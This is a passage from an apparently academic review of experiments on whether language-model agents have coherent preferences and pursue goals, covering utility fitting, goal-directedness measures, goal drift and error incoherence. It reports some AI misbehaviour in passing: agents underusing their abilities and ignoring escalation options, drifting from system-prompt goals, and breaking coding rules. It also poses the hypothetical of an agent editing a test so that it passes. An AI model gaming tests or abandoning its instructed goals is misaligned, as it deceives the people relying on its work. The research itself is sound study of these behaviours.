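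In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) judged that the early work showed rational choices only in small, constrained tasks, such as a handful of budget decisions. They tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. For each question, they gave the model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They typically asked each question ten times, and also asked it with the options swapped. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm that concentrated on pairs whose ranking was still unclear.

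Answers varied between repeats, so they fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats each outcome's utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The language model picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the mean of x is one above the mean of y and each variance is 0.5. The denominator is then √1 = 1, and the model picks x with probability Φ(1), or about 84%. If a third outcome w has a mean one below that of y and the same variance, the formula also predicts that the model picks x over w about 98% of the time. The main test of the formula is whether such predictions hold for pairs not used in the fit.

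The conditions for a utility function held better as models got larger, and preference cycles became rare. Answering by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples of options, but the largest models produced cycles in under 1%, which rules out the idea that their answers are noise.

The evidence on completeness is weaker. Mazeika and colleagues measured how decisive the models were, but completeness allows indifference, and a forced choice produces an answer even if the model has no preference.

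They compared a model's utility for a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average of its utilities for $100 and nothing. The gap shrank as models grew, including when the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves, as with a future election with several possible winners.

They then tested whether models value some states as means to others. Each of 20 small scenarios had two starting states and two end states, with fixed chances of moving between them. If only endings matter, and the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, then a start that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should be worth 0.7. Larger models' utilities came closer to this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion *less* likely. These results are some evidence that models value states as means, but a model that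 had only learned to associate hard work with promotion might produce the same ratings.

Finally, they asked questions with no listed options, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option in just over 60% of cases. This is the closest the study comes to showing that models maximize utility, but the fitted utilities failed to predict almost 40% of the answers.

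GPT-4o discounted delayed money hyperbolically, as people tend to, which does not fit a consistent maximizer well. Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens out. Suppose an agent divides the value of money t months away by 1 + 0.2t. It takes $1,000 today over $1,100 next month, because the $1,100 is worth only $917 to it now. But it prefers $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve, and if it keeps discounting this way, it will reverse that preference when the twelfth month arrives.

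### Option order and wording

Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the options, which can hide the effect of order. A choice probability of 84% could mean that the model picks x 84% of the time in either position, or that it always picks x when x comes first and picks it 68% of the time when x comes second.

"Utility Engineering" defends averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. The paper concludes that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". Averaging also improved predictions for held-out pairs across many models.

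This is a reasonable account of what the model values, but the model might instead have no ranking of cars and moderate sums of money. If the offer rises to $3,100, an exactly indifferent agent should take the money, while an agent with no ranking might go on answering "A". Jumping straight to $10,000 can't distinguish the two. The position effect also matters in practice. A coding agent that favours the first tool in its list will call that tool, and nobody averages its actions over the possible orders of the list.

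The study includes some good checks on wording. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, rephrased questions, and prompts that began with long software-engineering logs. But a high correlation shows that the ranking is stable, and the size of the preferences could still change a lot.

The study's best-known claim, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, depends on how strong the model's preferences are. One critic reran part of the work with the released code and suspected that models were instead answering which piece of news they would rather hear. When the critic rewrote the options so that each also stated who would die, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. Under the original wording, and in one option order, GPT-4o-mini had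 chosen $30 for itself over saving someone from a terminal illness 68% of the time. The study's first author replied that the model always saved the life when he tried that prompt, and that sums of money ranked near the bottom anyway. The $30 answer may be a fluke, but the effect of the rewording doesn't depend on it.

### More of a good thing

A utility function should also apply to outcomes slightly better or worse than those on the list. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. After checks, they kept 100 of these sets and compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model should prefer a large improvement in some area to an unrelated statement at least as often as it prefers a modest improvement in that area to the same statement.

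When models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97% of the time. But when they compared the versions with outside statements, the win rate rose or stayed level at every step in only 59.5% of cases on average. This figure ranged from 10.1% for a model with no post-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning.

The test is strict, since a single dip in a ladder counts as a failure. Each ladder has six steps, so if dips were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean only about 8% of steps went the wrong way. The general trend was also strong. The models evidently respond to how good an outcome is, but they don't order outcomes as finely as a single utility function would.

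The finding on scale is harder to reconcile with Mazeika and colleagues' results. Without reasoning, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, scored slightly higher than the largest GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues caution that developers often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Reasoning also had mixed effects, raising the score of every GPT-5.4 model but lowering that of GLM-4.5.

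### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Mazeika and colleagues mainly measured stated preferences. When critics objected that such answers may not predict action, Mazeika compared them to a person saying he hates people from some country, which is worrying even without evidence that he would harm anyone. That is a fair reason to study the answers, but it doesn't show that they guide behaviour.

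The distinction between stated and revealed preferences is hard to draw for language models. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) treats general principles as stated preferences and decisions in concrete scenarios as revealed ones. But a model that decides whether to divert a trolley in a hypothetical scenario is still only answering a question. The measured agreement between the two also depends on which answers a researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that letting models give neutral answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation with their forced choices in scenarios. Allowing neutral answers in the scenarios drove the correlation to near zero or below, because many models kept answering "Depends" or "Equal Preference".

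In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models do the tasks they chose. Given a shorter and a longer version of the same job, a model was usually more likely to pick the shorter one if the job was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than if it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. It is hard to see why a developer would have trained models to have it, since much of the work customers want done is tedious.

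More capable models also had fewer preference cycles when choosing which questions to answer (correlation −0.67). This is better evidence for the earlier finding. But for professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance, once the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. They prefer to include those models, because a cycle caused by option order is still incoherent. Mazeika and colleagues would interpret much of the same behaviour as indifference.

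A more demanding test separates a model's beliefs from its preferences. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four model set-ups medical cases and asked, in separate prompts, for the probability of a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then estimated which utilities for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral best explained the decisions.

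Suppose those costs are 1, 4 and 0.5. The expected costs, and the decision a rational agent would make, are:

| Probability of disease | Diagnose | Rule out | Defer | Rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Rule out |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | Defer |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | Diagnose |

The best-fitting costs matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions, while the costs that the models gave when asked matched only 24% to 60%. This comparison favors the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the decisions, and some models deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit. Even so, a model's description of its own priorities seems to predict its decisions poorly.

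When the researchers pasted a model's own probability estimate into the prompt, the match rose to between 85% and 100%, but the costs also changed substantially. That change weakens what would otherwise be excellent support for the maximizing claim, because a maximizer with fixed costs would have no reason to revise them after reading its own estimate. Within a single prompt, these models behave much like maximizers, but a small change to the prompt can change what they seem to be maximizing.

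Preferences fitted to models' answers to questions also predict their choices in games imperfectly. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such preferences to predict choices in the last round of several games, where there is no later round to plan for. In every game, the models took more for themselves than predicted.

### Do the preferences affect the work?

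If a model wants an outcome, it should work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, telling it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won a competition. The outcome came from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other models judged the entries without seeing what was at stake.

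The entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models had room to improve, since telling them to make their best effort produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a companion article, replies that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did make the work worse, and that the models' reasoning seldom showed suspicion. This is a good reply, but training against harmful requests could make a model do worse work even if it doubted the story.

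The result is strong evidence against the idea that these particular utilities drive behaviour, but not against other versions of the maximizing claim. An agent with the fixed goal of doing what the user wants would have no reason to write a worse essay because the prize money went to the wrong cause, and it might well try harder when the user asked it to.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute put models in a tool loop. They first had five models rank organizations that might receive donations. The rankings predicted the models' donation advice, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but asking a model which of two organizations a user should support is nearly the same as asking it to rank them. The models also refused more often to give advice about organizations they ranked low.

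The link was much weaker on a different task, a reading test in which correct answers supposedly earned money for one of the organizations. Two models did slightly better for the organizations they preferred, one leaned the other way, and two showed no clear effect. The largest difference was under one percentage point.

Slama and colleagues tested the tool loop by giving the models a command line, Python and web search, and setting them 53 general-assistant tasks and 16 cybersecurity tasks. Each model worked on behalf of its five favourite and five least favourite organizations. The models' preferences made no significant difference to their success on either set of tasks. With five runs per task for each organization, the experiment could have detected a large effect, but not one as small as the difference in the reading test.

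## Task experiments that test whether agents pursue a given goal

An agent that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or may have it and not use it. Only unused ability counts against the claim that the agent is maximizing the goal in its instructions, but a success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. Some researchers have therefore built small environments in which they know the best action and can estimate how well the agent would do if it fully used its abilities.

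### Adjusting for ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities and resources toward a given goal. In symbols:

GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max over π′ in Π_c of E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀])

R is the score on the task, π is the agent's policy, and π₀ is a policy that acts at random. Π_c is the set of policies with the same relevant abilities, c, as the agent. An agent gets 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow.

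Suppose a model has five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. The two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. If the model can measure well enough to find the tallest blocks, but its towers average 16.5 cm, then:

GD = (16.5 − 15.0) / (17.5 − 15.0) = 0.6

Another model might build the same towers but measure so poorly that 16.5 cm is the best it could do. Its goal-directedness would be 1, because it has no unused ability.

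Nobody can observe what a model would have done with full effort, so Everitt and colleagues estimate the 17.5 from subtasks. For the tower, they measure the model's errors when it only has to find the height of one block. They then simulate the tower task 10,000 times, adding those errors to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seem tallest.

Each measurement of a block's height is noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the height, and the model has information that repeating measurements helps. With one measurement each, an 8.3 cm block will look shorter than a 7.5 cm block about 24% of the time. Averaging nine measurements of each block reduces this to about 2%.

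Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each of three, four and five blocks. There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering.** Build the tallest two-block tower, as above.
- **Cognitive effort.** Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible, and state the answer.
- **Plan and execute.** Do the same, but actually build the towers. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each status update has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
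- **Combined.** Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

Most models were not fully goal-directed, especially when they had to measure blocks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements. It then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more.

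Most of the models also arranged the blocks worse than they could have, so efficiency doesn't excuse their taking fewer measurements, although it can be sensible not to measure an obviously short block exactly. Long prompts don't explain the drop either, according to a separate check. The two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored close enough to 1 that their shortfall could be chance.

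Encouragement had a modest effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash built taller towers when the system prompt told it to "really go for it" and shorter ones when the prompt suggested that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below its estimated ability. An agent that was already doing all it could to maximize the tower's height would not have built a taller one when encouraged.

The models ranked similarly on all four tasks, and their ranking roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is some evidence that the measure captures a general trait of a model, although every task involved blocks.

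The method depends on several assumptions. If a model also puts less than full effort into the subtasks, the method will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. If the model doesn't understand how the subtasks fit together, a gap in its planning ability will look like a lack of effort. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always seemed to have the right approach, though on three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

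The measure also covers only the goal stated in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, and a model that measures each block once could be maximizing some mixture of tower height and brevity. A low score is therefore evidence only against the claim that the model maximizes the stated goal. An experiment could investigate this by attaching an explicit penalty to each measurement and varying its size. A model that trades height against effort should measure less as the penalty grows.

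### Tests on newer models

The eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models but left them out because they often made up the environment's responses.

More recent experiments suggest that gathering too little information is no longer the main problem, at least in some settings. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested eight frontier model set-ups on software-repair tasks with deliberate obstacles, in 19,371 runs. When the agent needed outside help to get past the obstacle, it collected enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs. Yet in 33.5% of runs it carried on until its budget ran out.

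Whether continuing a hopeless repair is irrational depends on how success is measured. If only a finished repair counts, stopping and failing both score zero, so the agent loses nothing by continuing. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, which implied that not finishing was acceptable, cut the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. Many of the agents could evidently stop, and did so once the interface made stopping a legitimate result.

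More measurements don't guarantee better conclusions either. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), agents ran experiments on genes to diagnose a fault in a simulated system. Models that ran more experiments tended to diagnose better, but within any one model the number of experiments was almost unrelated to success (a correlation of −0.05). An experiment's usefulness depends on whether it can distinguish between the possible causes, which the number of experiments doesn't measure.

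A more basic test is to take the goal away. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, stopped agents partway through tasks in a simulated household, a science laboratory and an online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx", left everything else unchanged, and told the agents they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol still took an action in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop.

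In household situations, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7% of the time when the recent history suggested an obvious next step, such as putting down an object after carrying it to a shelf. It acted only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose between objects or destinations.

This result is weaker evidence against the rational-agent framework than it seems. If an agent has already picked up a book and walked to a shelf, those actions are decent evidence of what the user wanted, and a rational agent might carry on. Buying a product without knowing what the customer asked for is harder to defend, since the agent could easily have asked.

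Liu and colleagues also ran a version that rules out this explanation. They replaced the task with a different, clear one that made the originally recorded action wrong. They then fine-tuned small open-weight models on recorded sessions. In most settings, the models repeated the recorded action more often as training went on. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

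Their explanation is plausible. A model can predict the next action in a recorded session by checking the task or by continuing a familiar routine. Both methods predict equally well, so imitation training does little to favor checking the task. The findings are good evidence that habit can look like goal pursuit in small models after narrow training. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, which had much broader training.

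### Maps and plans inside the model

An agent can also make a bad move because it has misread its surroundings. Researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether this has happened or the agent isn't pursuing the goal, so some also look inside the model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model whose weights are public. The agent moves one square at a time through a grid with walls toward a goal square, and its prompt includes the whole grid as text. A search algorithm finds the shortest route, so the researchers can mark every move as optimal or not.

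The agent did worse on larger grids and on more maze-like ones. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the agent was responding to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

The agent succeeded in every run when it needed a key to open a door. But when Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. An agent trying only to reach the goal square has no use for this key. A more likely explanation, which they also favour, is that the model associates keys with progress because keys usually matter in games.

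They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict what was in each square from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe was right about 75% of the time using activations from just before the model started reasoning, and 60% of the time using activations from just after. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but located walls less precisely.

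Arghal and colleagues then worked out which moves would have been optimal if this decoded map were correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

This comparison is clever but calls for caution, for two reasons. First, the agent has only four possible moves, and often more than one is optimal, so some of its mistakes will fit an inaccurate map by luck. Second, the agent's moves were optimal more often on the true grid (about 87% of the time) than on the decoded map (82.5%). If the decoded map were a faithful copy of what the agent acts on, it should explain the moves better than the true grid does. The probe's errors may account for the difference, but in that case they may also account for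 some of the matches.

A second kind of probe tested for plans by predicting the agent's moves from the model's activations. It predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activations just before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activations just after, compared with 25% for guessing. From the earlier activations, it predicted the next five moves in a row 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline, since an agent crossing an open grid often repeats the same move. Still, the model seems to hold some information about where it is going beyond the next step, which a simple reflex agent wouldn't need.

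Information can be present in a model without the model using it, so Arghal and colleagues tried to change the agent's moves by replacing activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where they had read the map, had no effect.

### The belief-action gap

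A follow-up study shares several authors and uses the same model. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of an agent's failure comes from not knowing where it is and how much from not acting on what it knows. They recorded 3,194 decisions across 200 runs on one grid with a key and a locked door.

The calculation needs a belief, a set of values and an action. The belief, q(s), comes from probes that give a probability for each possible state *s*. A state combines the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open.

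The values come from inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with behaviour and looks for values that would explain it. It resembles fitting a utility function to a model's stated choices, but the data are moves and not answers. If T(s, a) is the state that action *a* leads to and g is the value of a state, the method assumes that:

P(a | s) = exp(β × g(T(s, a))) / Σ_a′ exp(β × g(T(s, a′)))

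β sets how strongly the values influence the choice, as in MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. The researchers set β to 1 and choose the g that makes the recorded moves most probable.

The regret of a move is the value it gives up compared with the best available move:

ρ(s, a) = max_a′ g(T(s, a′)) − g(T(s, a))

Averaging this over the agent's belief gives its expected regret, Δ, which splits exactly into two parts, Δ = R + I:

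- R = max_a′ E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]
- I = E[max_a′ g(T(s, a′))] − max_a′ E[g(T(s, a′))]

R is the belief-action gap, which compares the agent's move with the best single move given its beliefs. I is the value of knowing the state, which is how much better the agent could expect to do if it knew its location before moving.

Suppose the agent believes there is a 60% chance that the key is one step to its left and a 40% chance that the key is one step to its right. Having the key is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0.

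| Move | Key on the left (60%) | Key on the right (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

If the agent goes right, its expected score is 0.4. An agent that knew where the key was would get 1, so the regret is 0.6. Of this, 0.4 comes from not knowing where the key is, since even the better move has an expected score of only 0.6. The other 0.2 is the belief-action gap, the only part that comes from failing to act on the available information.

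Okcu and colleagues compared moves that the model made immediately, without reasoning, with moves it made after reasoning:

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |

Reasoning cut the belief-action gap by about 43%, but the decoded beliefs became less precise, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from the model working out its location more precisely. The gap also fell on states the probes weren't trained on, from 0.316 to 0.199, but total regret barely changed.

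These numbers depend on the fitted values, which predict the agent's moves poorly. For states outside the training data, they predicted 29.2% of moves without reasoning and 45.2% after reasoning, while blind guessing among the four possible moves gets 25%. So the gap of 0.467 measures how far the agent strayed from a set of preferences that barely describes it. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, and because values have no natural unit, part of the drop could be a change of scale. The drop persists for other settings of β, but this doesn't rule out a change of scale, because those settings change both fits in the same way.

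A much simpler description, that the agent is trying to get to the goal, may predict its moves better than the fitted values do. Okcu and colleagues repeatedly interrupted the model's reasoning and checked which move it currently favoured. In 76.7% of these checks, the move was on a shortest route to the next objective. The comparison with the fitted values isn't like-for-like, because two moves can tie for shortest and the model can still switch to a different move after a check.

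The activations also seem to contain the information the agent needs to choose well. In a related experiment with four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4% of the agent's actual moves. When the researchers trained it on the moves a perfect planner would make, it predicted 96.0% of those. The agent's inconsistency may therefore explain much of the low accuracy on its own moves. Repeated runs can measure that inconsistency more directly.

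The clearest evidence comes from editing the model's reasoning. In 396 cases where two decisions had ended in different moves, Okcu and colleagues inserted part of the reasoning from one into the prompt for the other. The model then gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that went with the inserted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move.

When the researchers added one sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model switched to it in every case where its confidence in the original move was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where its confidence was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. The grid was in the prompt throughout, so an agent that checked the suggestion against the goal could have rejected it.

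In three cases, the agent walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. Three cases are too few to tell how common this is, and the question may have drawn out information that the model hadn't used when it moved. But they show that an agent can have access to a relevant fact and still make a move that the fact rules out.

### Goal drift

A longer task brings another way to fail, which researchers call goal drift: the agent gradually moves away from its original objective. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt tells the agent to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to care about the environment. Profitable stocks and green stocks never overlap, so each investment serves only one of the goals. The amount of drift at time *t*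 is:

D_t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that serve the goal − money in stocks that oppose it) / total money

D_t is 0 if all the money serves the goal and 1 if none does. If the goal is profit and the agent has put $80 into profitable stocks and $20 into green ones, D_t is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.2.

Over 30 steps of this pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but seven newer set-ups, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no drift or almost none. When newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it.

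This counts against the maximizing claim. Past trades determine what a profit-maximizing agent now owns, but they shouldn't affect what is worth owning. A model that continues the pattern in its context is behaving much more like a text predictor. The system prompt stated the goal explicitly and nobody had withdrawn it, which weakens the objection that the history is evidence of what the fund's managers will accept.

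Some of the drift was partial. In a version where the goal switched partway through from cutting emissions to making a profit, several models that took over put new money into profitable stocks but didn't sell the green ones. A profit maximizer would have rearranged the whole portfolio. But unclear instructions can cause the same behaviour. In the takeover test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

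A model's own history can have the same effect as another model's history. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models mostly switched.

The results depend a lot on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the newer models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and the runs differed in length, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Each fund experiment also had only ten runs, and each emergency room experiment had five.

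An agent's drift away from its instructions can have a consistent direction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a standing rule about how to write the code. Comments in the files gave reasons to break the rule. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more often as the requests went on, and by the ninth request it did so in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it showed little drift.

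The instruction seems to compete with a preference the model learned in training, and the comments seem to determine which one prevails. Forgetting wouldn't produce this asymmetry. The result supports stable preferences better than most evidence from stated choices does, because here the preference changes the agent's work. It doesn't show that the agent maximizes a single measure, since the same agent mostly obeyed the rule until the arguments accumulated. The experiment used small codebases and only three models. One of them, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from privacy when the comments encouraged it.

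### From small worlds to working agents

The fund and the coding sessions put the agent under pressure. Ordinary long projects seem to cause much less drift. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built 3D browser games from a written specification. A typical build took around a thousand model calls, and the scaffold compacted the context several times. AI reviewers judged whether a sample of each agent's operations still served the task. Between 96% and 100% did, depending on the agent, and the rate didn't fall toward the end of the largest projects.

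In most of the exceptions, the agent broke a rule about how to work, such as by starting to write code when told only to plan. This fits the earlier finding that compaction is more likely to lose constraints than to lose the task itself.

Bai and colleagues provide good evidence that current agents remember what they are building. But the reviewers saw only about 8% of the operations, and another AI reviewer might share their blind spots. More importantly, the reviewers judged whether each operation served the goal, which is a much lower standard than whether it was the best one available, so an agent could score 100% while using half of its ability.

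Kimi K3 may have done something like this. It stayed on task almost as well as GPT-6 Astra, and their games did about equally well on tests of the code. But players preferred GPT-6 Astra's games, which had an expected win rate of 69% against an average opponent, compared with 26% for Kimi K3's. Kimi K3 spent 63.5% of its debugging on checks that never displayed the game, while GPT-6 Astra spent nearly 90% of its debugging on full builds and live tests in a browser.

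Kimi K3's approach resembles measuring each block once and accepting the result. But Kimi K3 might be bad at live testing, in which case relying on code checks was reasonable. Nobody measured that ability separately, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Researchers can separate the two explanations in the block task because it divides neatly into parts and the best result is easy to calculate.

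*STOCKTAKE* (2026) tries to bring this kind of precision to a more realistic job. An agent makes weekly decisions for a business and must infer from noisy signs whether a supplier is failing or demand is shifting. Its skill score is 0 if it does no better than a policy that ignores the signs, and 1 if it matches an ideal reasoner with the same information. The score accounts for limits on the agent's information but not on its ability to reason from it, so a low score can still reflect a lack of ability.

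If a model can measure a block accurately but doesn't do so when its goal depends on it, that is enough to refute the claim that every language-model agent does its best to achieve the goal in its prompt. We can't use results from such a simple test environment to estimate how often agents fall short in real work, or by how much, because in real work there is usually no known best action, the user has several aims at once, and the agent can often ask the user questions.

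Small worlds may also make agents look worse than they are. Arghal and colleagues tried a version of their grid in which fog hid the squares the agent hadn't yet come near. Even GPT-5.1 kept retracing its steps and heading for known dead ends, which the researchers attributed to a lack of training on similar problems. A coding agent will probably do better at its usual work, because its developers have trained it heavily on similar material. But part of that advantage may come from well-practised routines, and an unfamiliar maze is one of the few settings where routines don't help much.

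## Repeated runs that separate systematic from random error

A single failed session is hard to interpret. If the coding agent leaves the bug in auth.ts, it may have pursued the wrong goal or made a random error. Running the same agent on the same task many times helps distinguish the two. An agent that maximizes "the test passes" should edit the test whenever its repair fails, because that is then the best way to make the test pass. If the agent has no steady aim, it might edit the test in one run, break a different file in the next, and give up in a third.

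In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently. He tested it with a small survey in which volunteers listed 60 animals, people, organizations and AI models. Five other people ranked the entities by intelligence, and six more ranked them by coherence. The instructions explained coherence partly as how well an entity's behaviour fits a single fixed utility function. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the survey measured only people's impressions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. Intelligent entities may also seem less coherent because their plans are harder to follow.

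### Bias, variance and their ratio

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced impressions with measured errors. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the co-authors. They split a model's error into a consistent part, bias, and a part that varies from run to run, variance:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means all its error comes from variation between runs.

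For a coding agent, count each test that passes as 1 and each test that fails as 0. If a test fails in a share f of the runs, then:

- the squared bias is f², the squared gap between the average result and a perfect one
- the variance is f × (1 − f), the scatter of single runs around that average
- the error is the sum of the two, which is f

A test that fails in 80% of runs has a squared bias of 0.64 and a variance of 0.16, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.2. A test that fails in 10% of runs has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.9. For a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. For a set of tasks, Hägele and colleagues divide the total variance by the total error.

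For multiple-choice questions, the split into bias and variance uses logarithms. The error is the average of −log p across runs, where p is the probability that a run assigns to the correct answer. The bias is −log p̄, where p̄ comes from a geometric average of all the runs' probabilities, and the variance is the error minus the bias.

The tasks were multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions from GPQA and MMLU, software repairs from SWE-bench, and safety questions on subjects such as being disconnected. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 samples used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, so the variance on those benchmarks includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling.

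### Longer reasoning, larger models

Length had the clearest effect. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose the longer a model reasoned about a question and the more actions it took in a coding task.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. A critic on the forum LessWrong suggested that the questions could still explain the result. A short argument can plausibly support only a few of the options, while a long one can support more, so the answers from longer runs would vary more regardless of which model wrote them.

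That worry about the cause seems reasonable. Another of the team's results also makes it hard to blame reasoning itself. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. But a user who gives an agent a long task should expect scattered errors whatever the cause.

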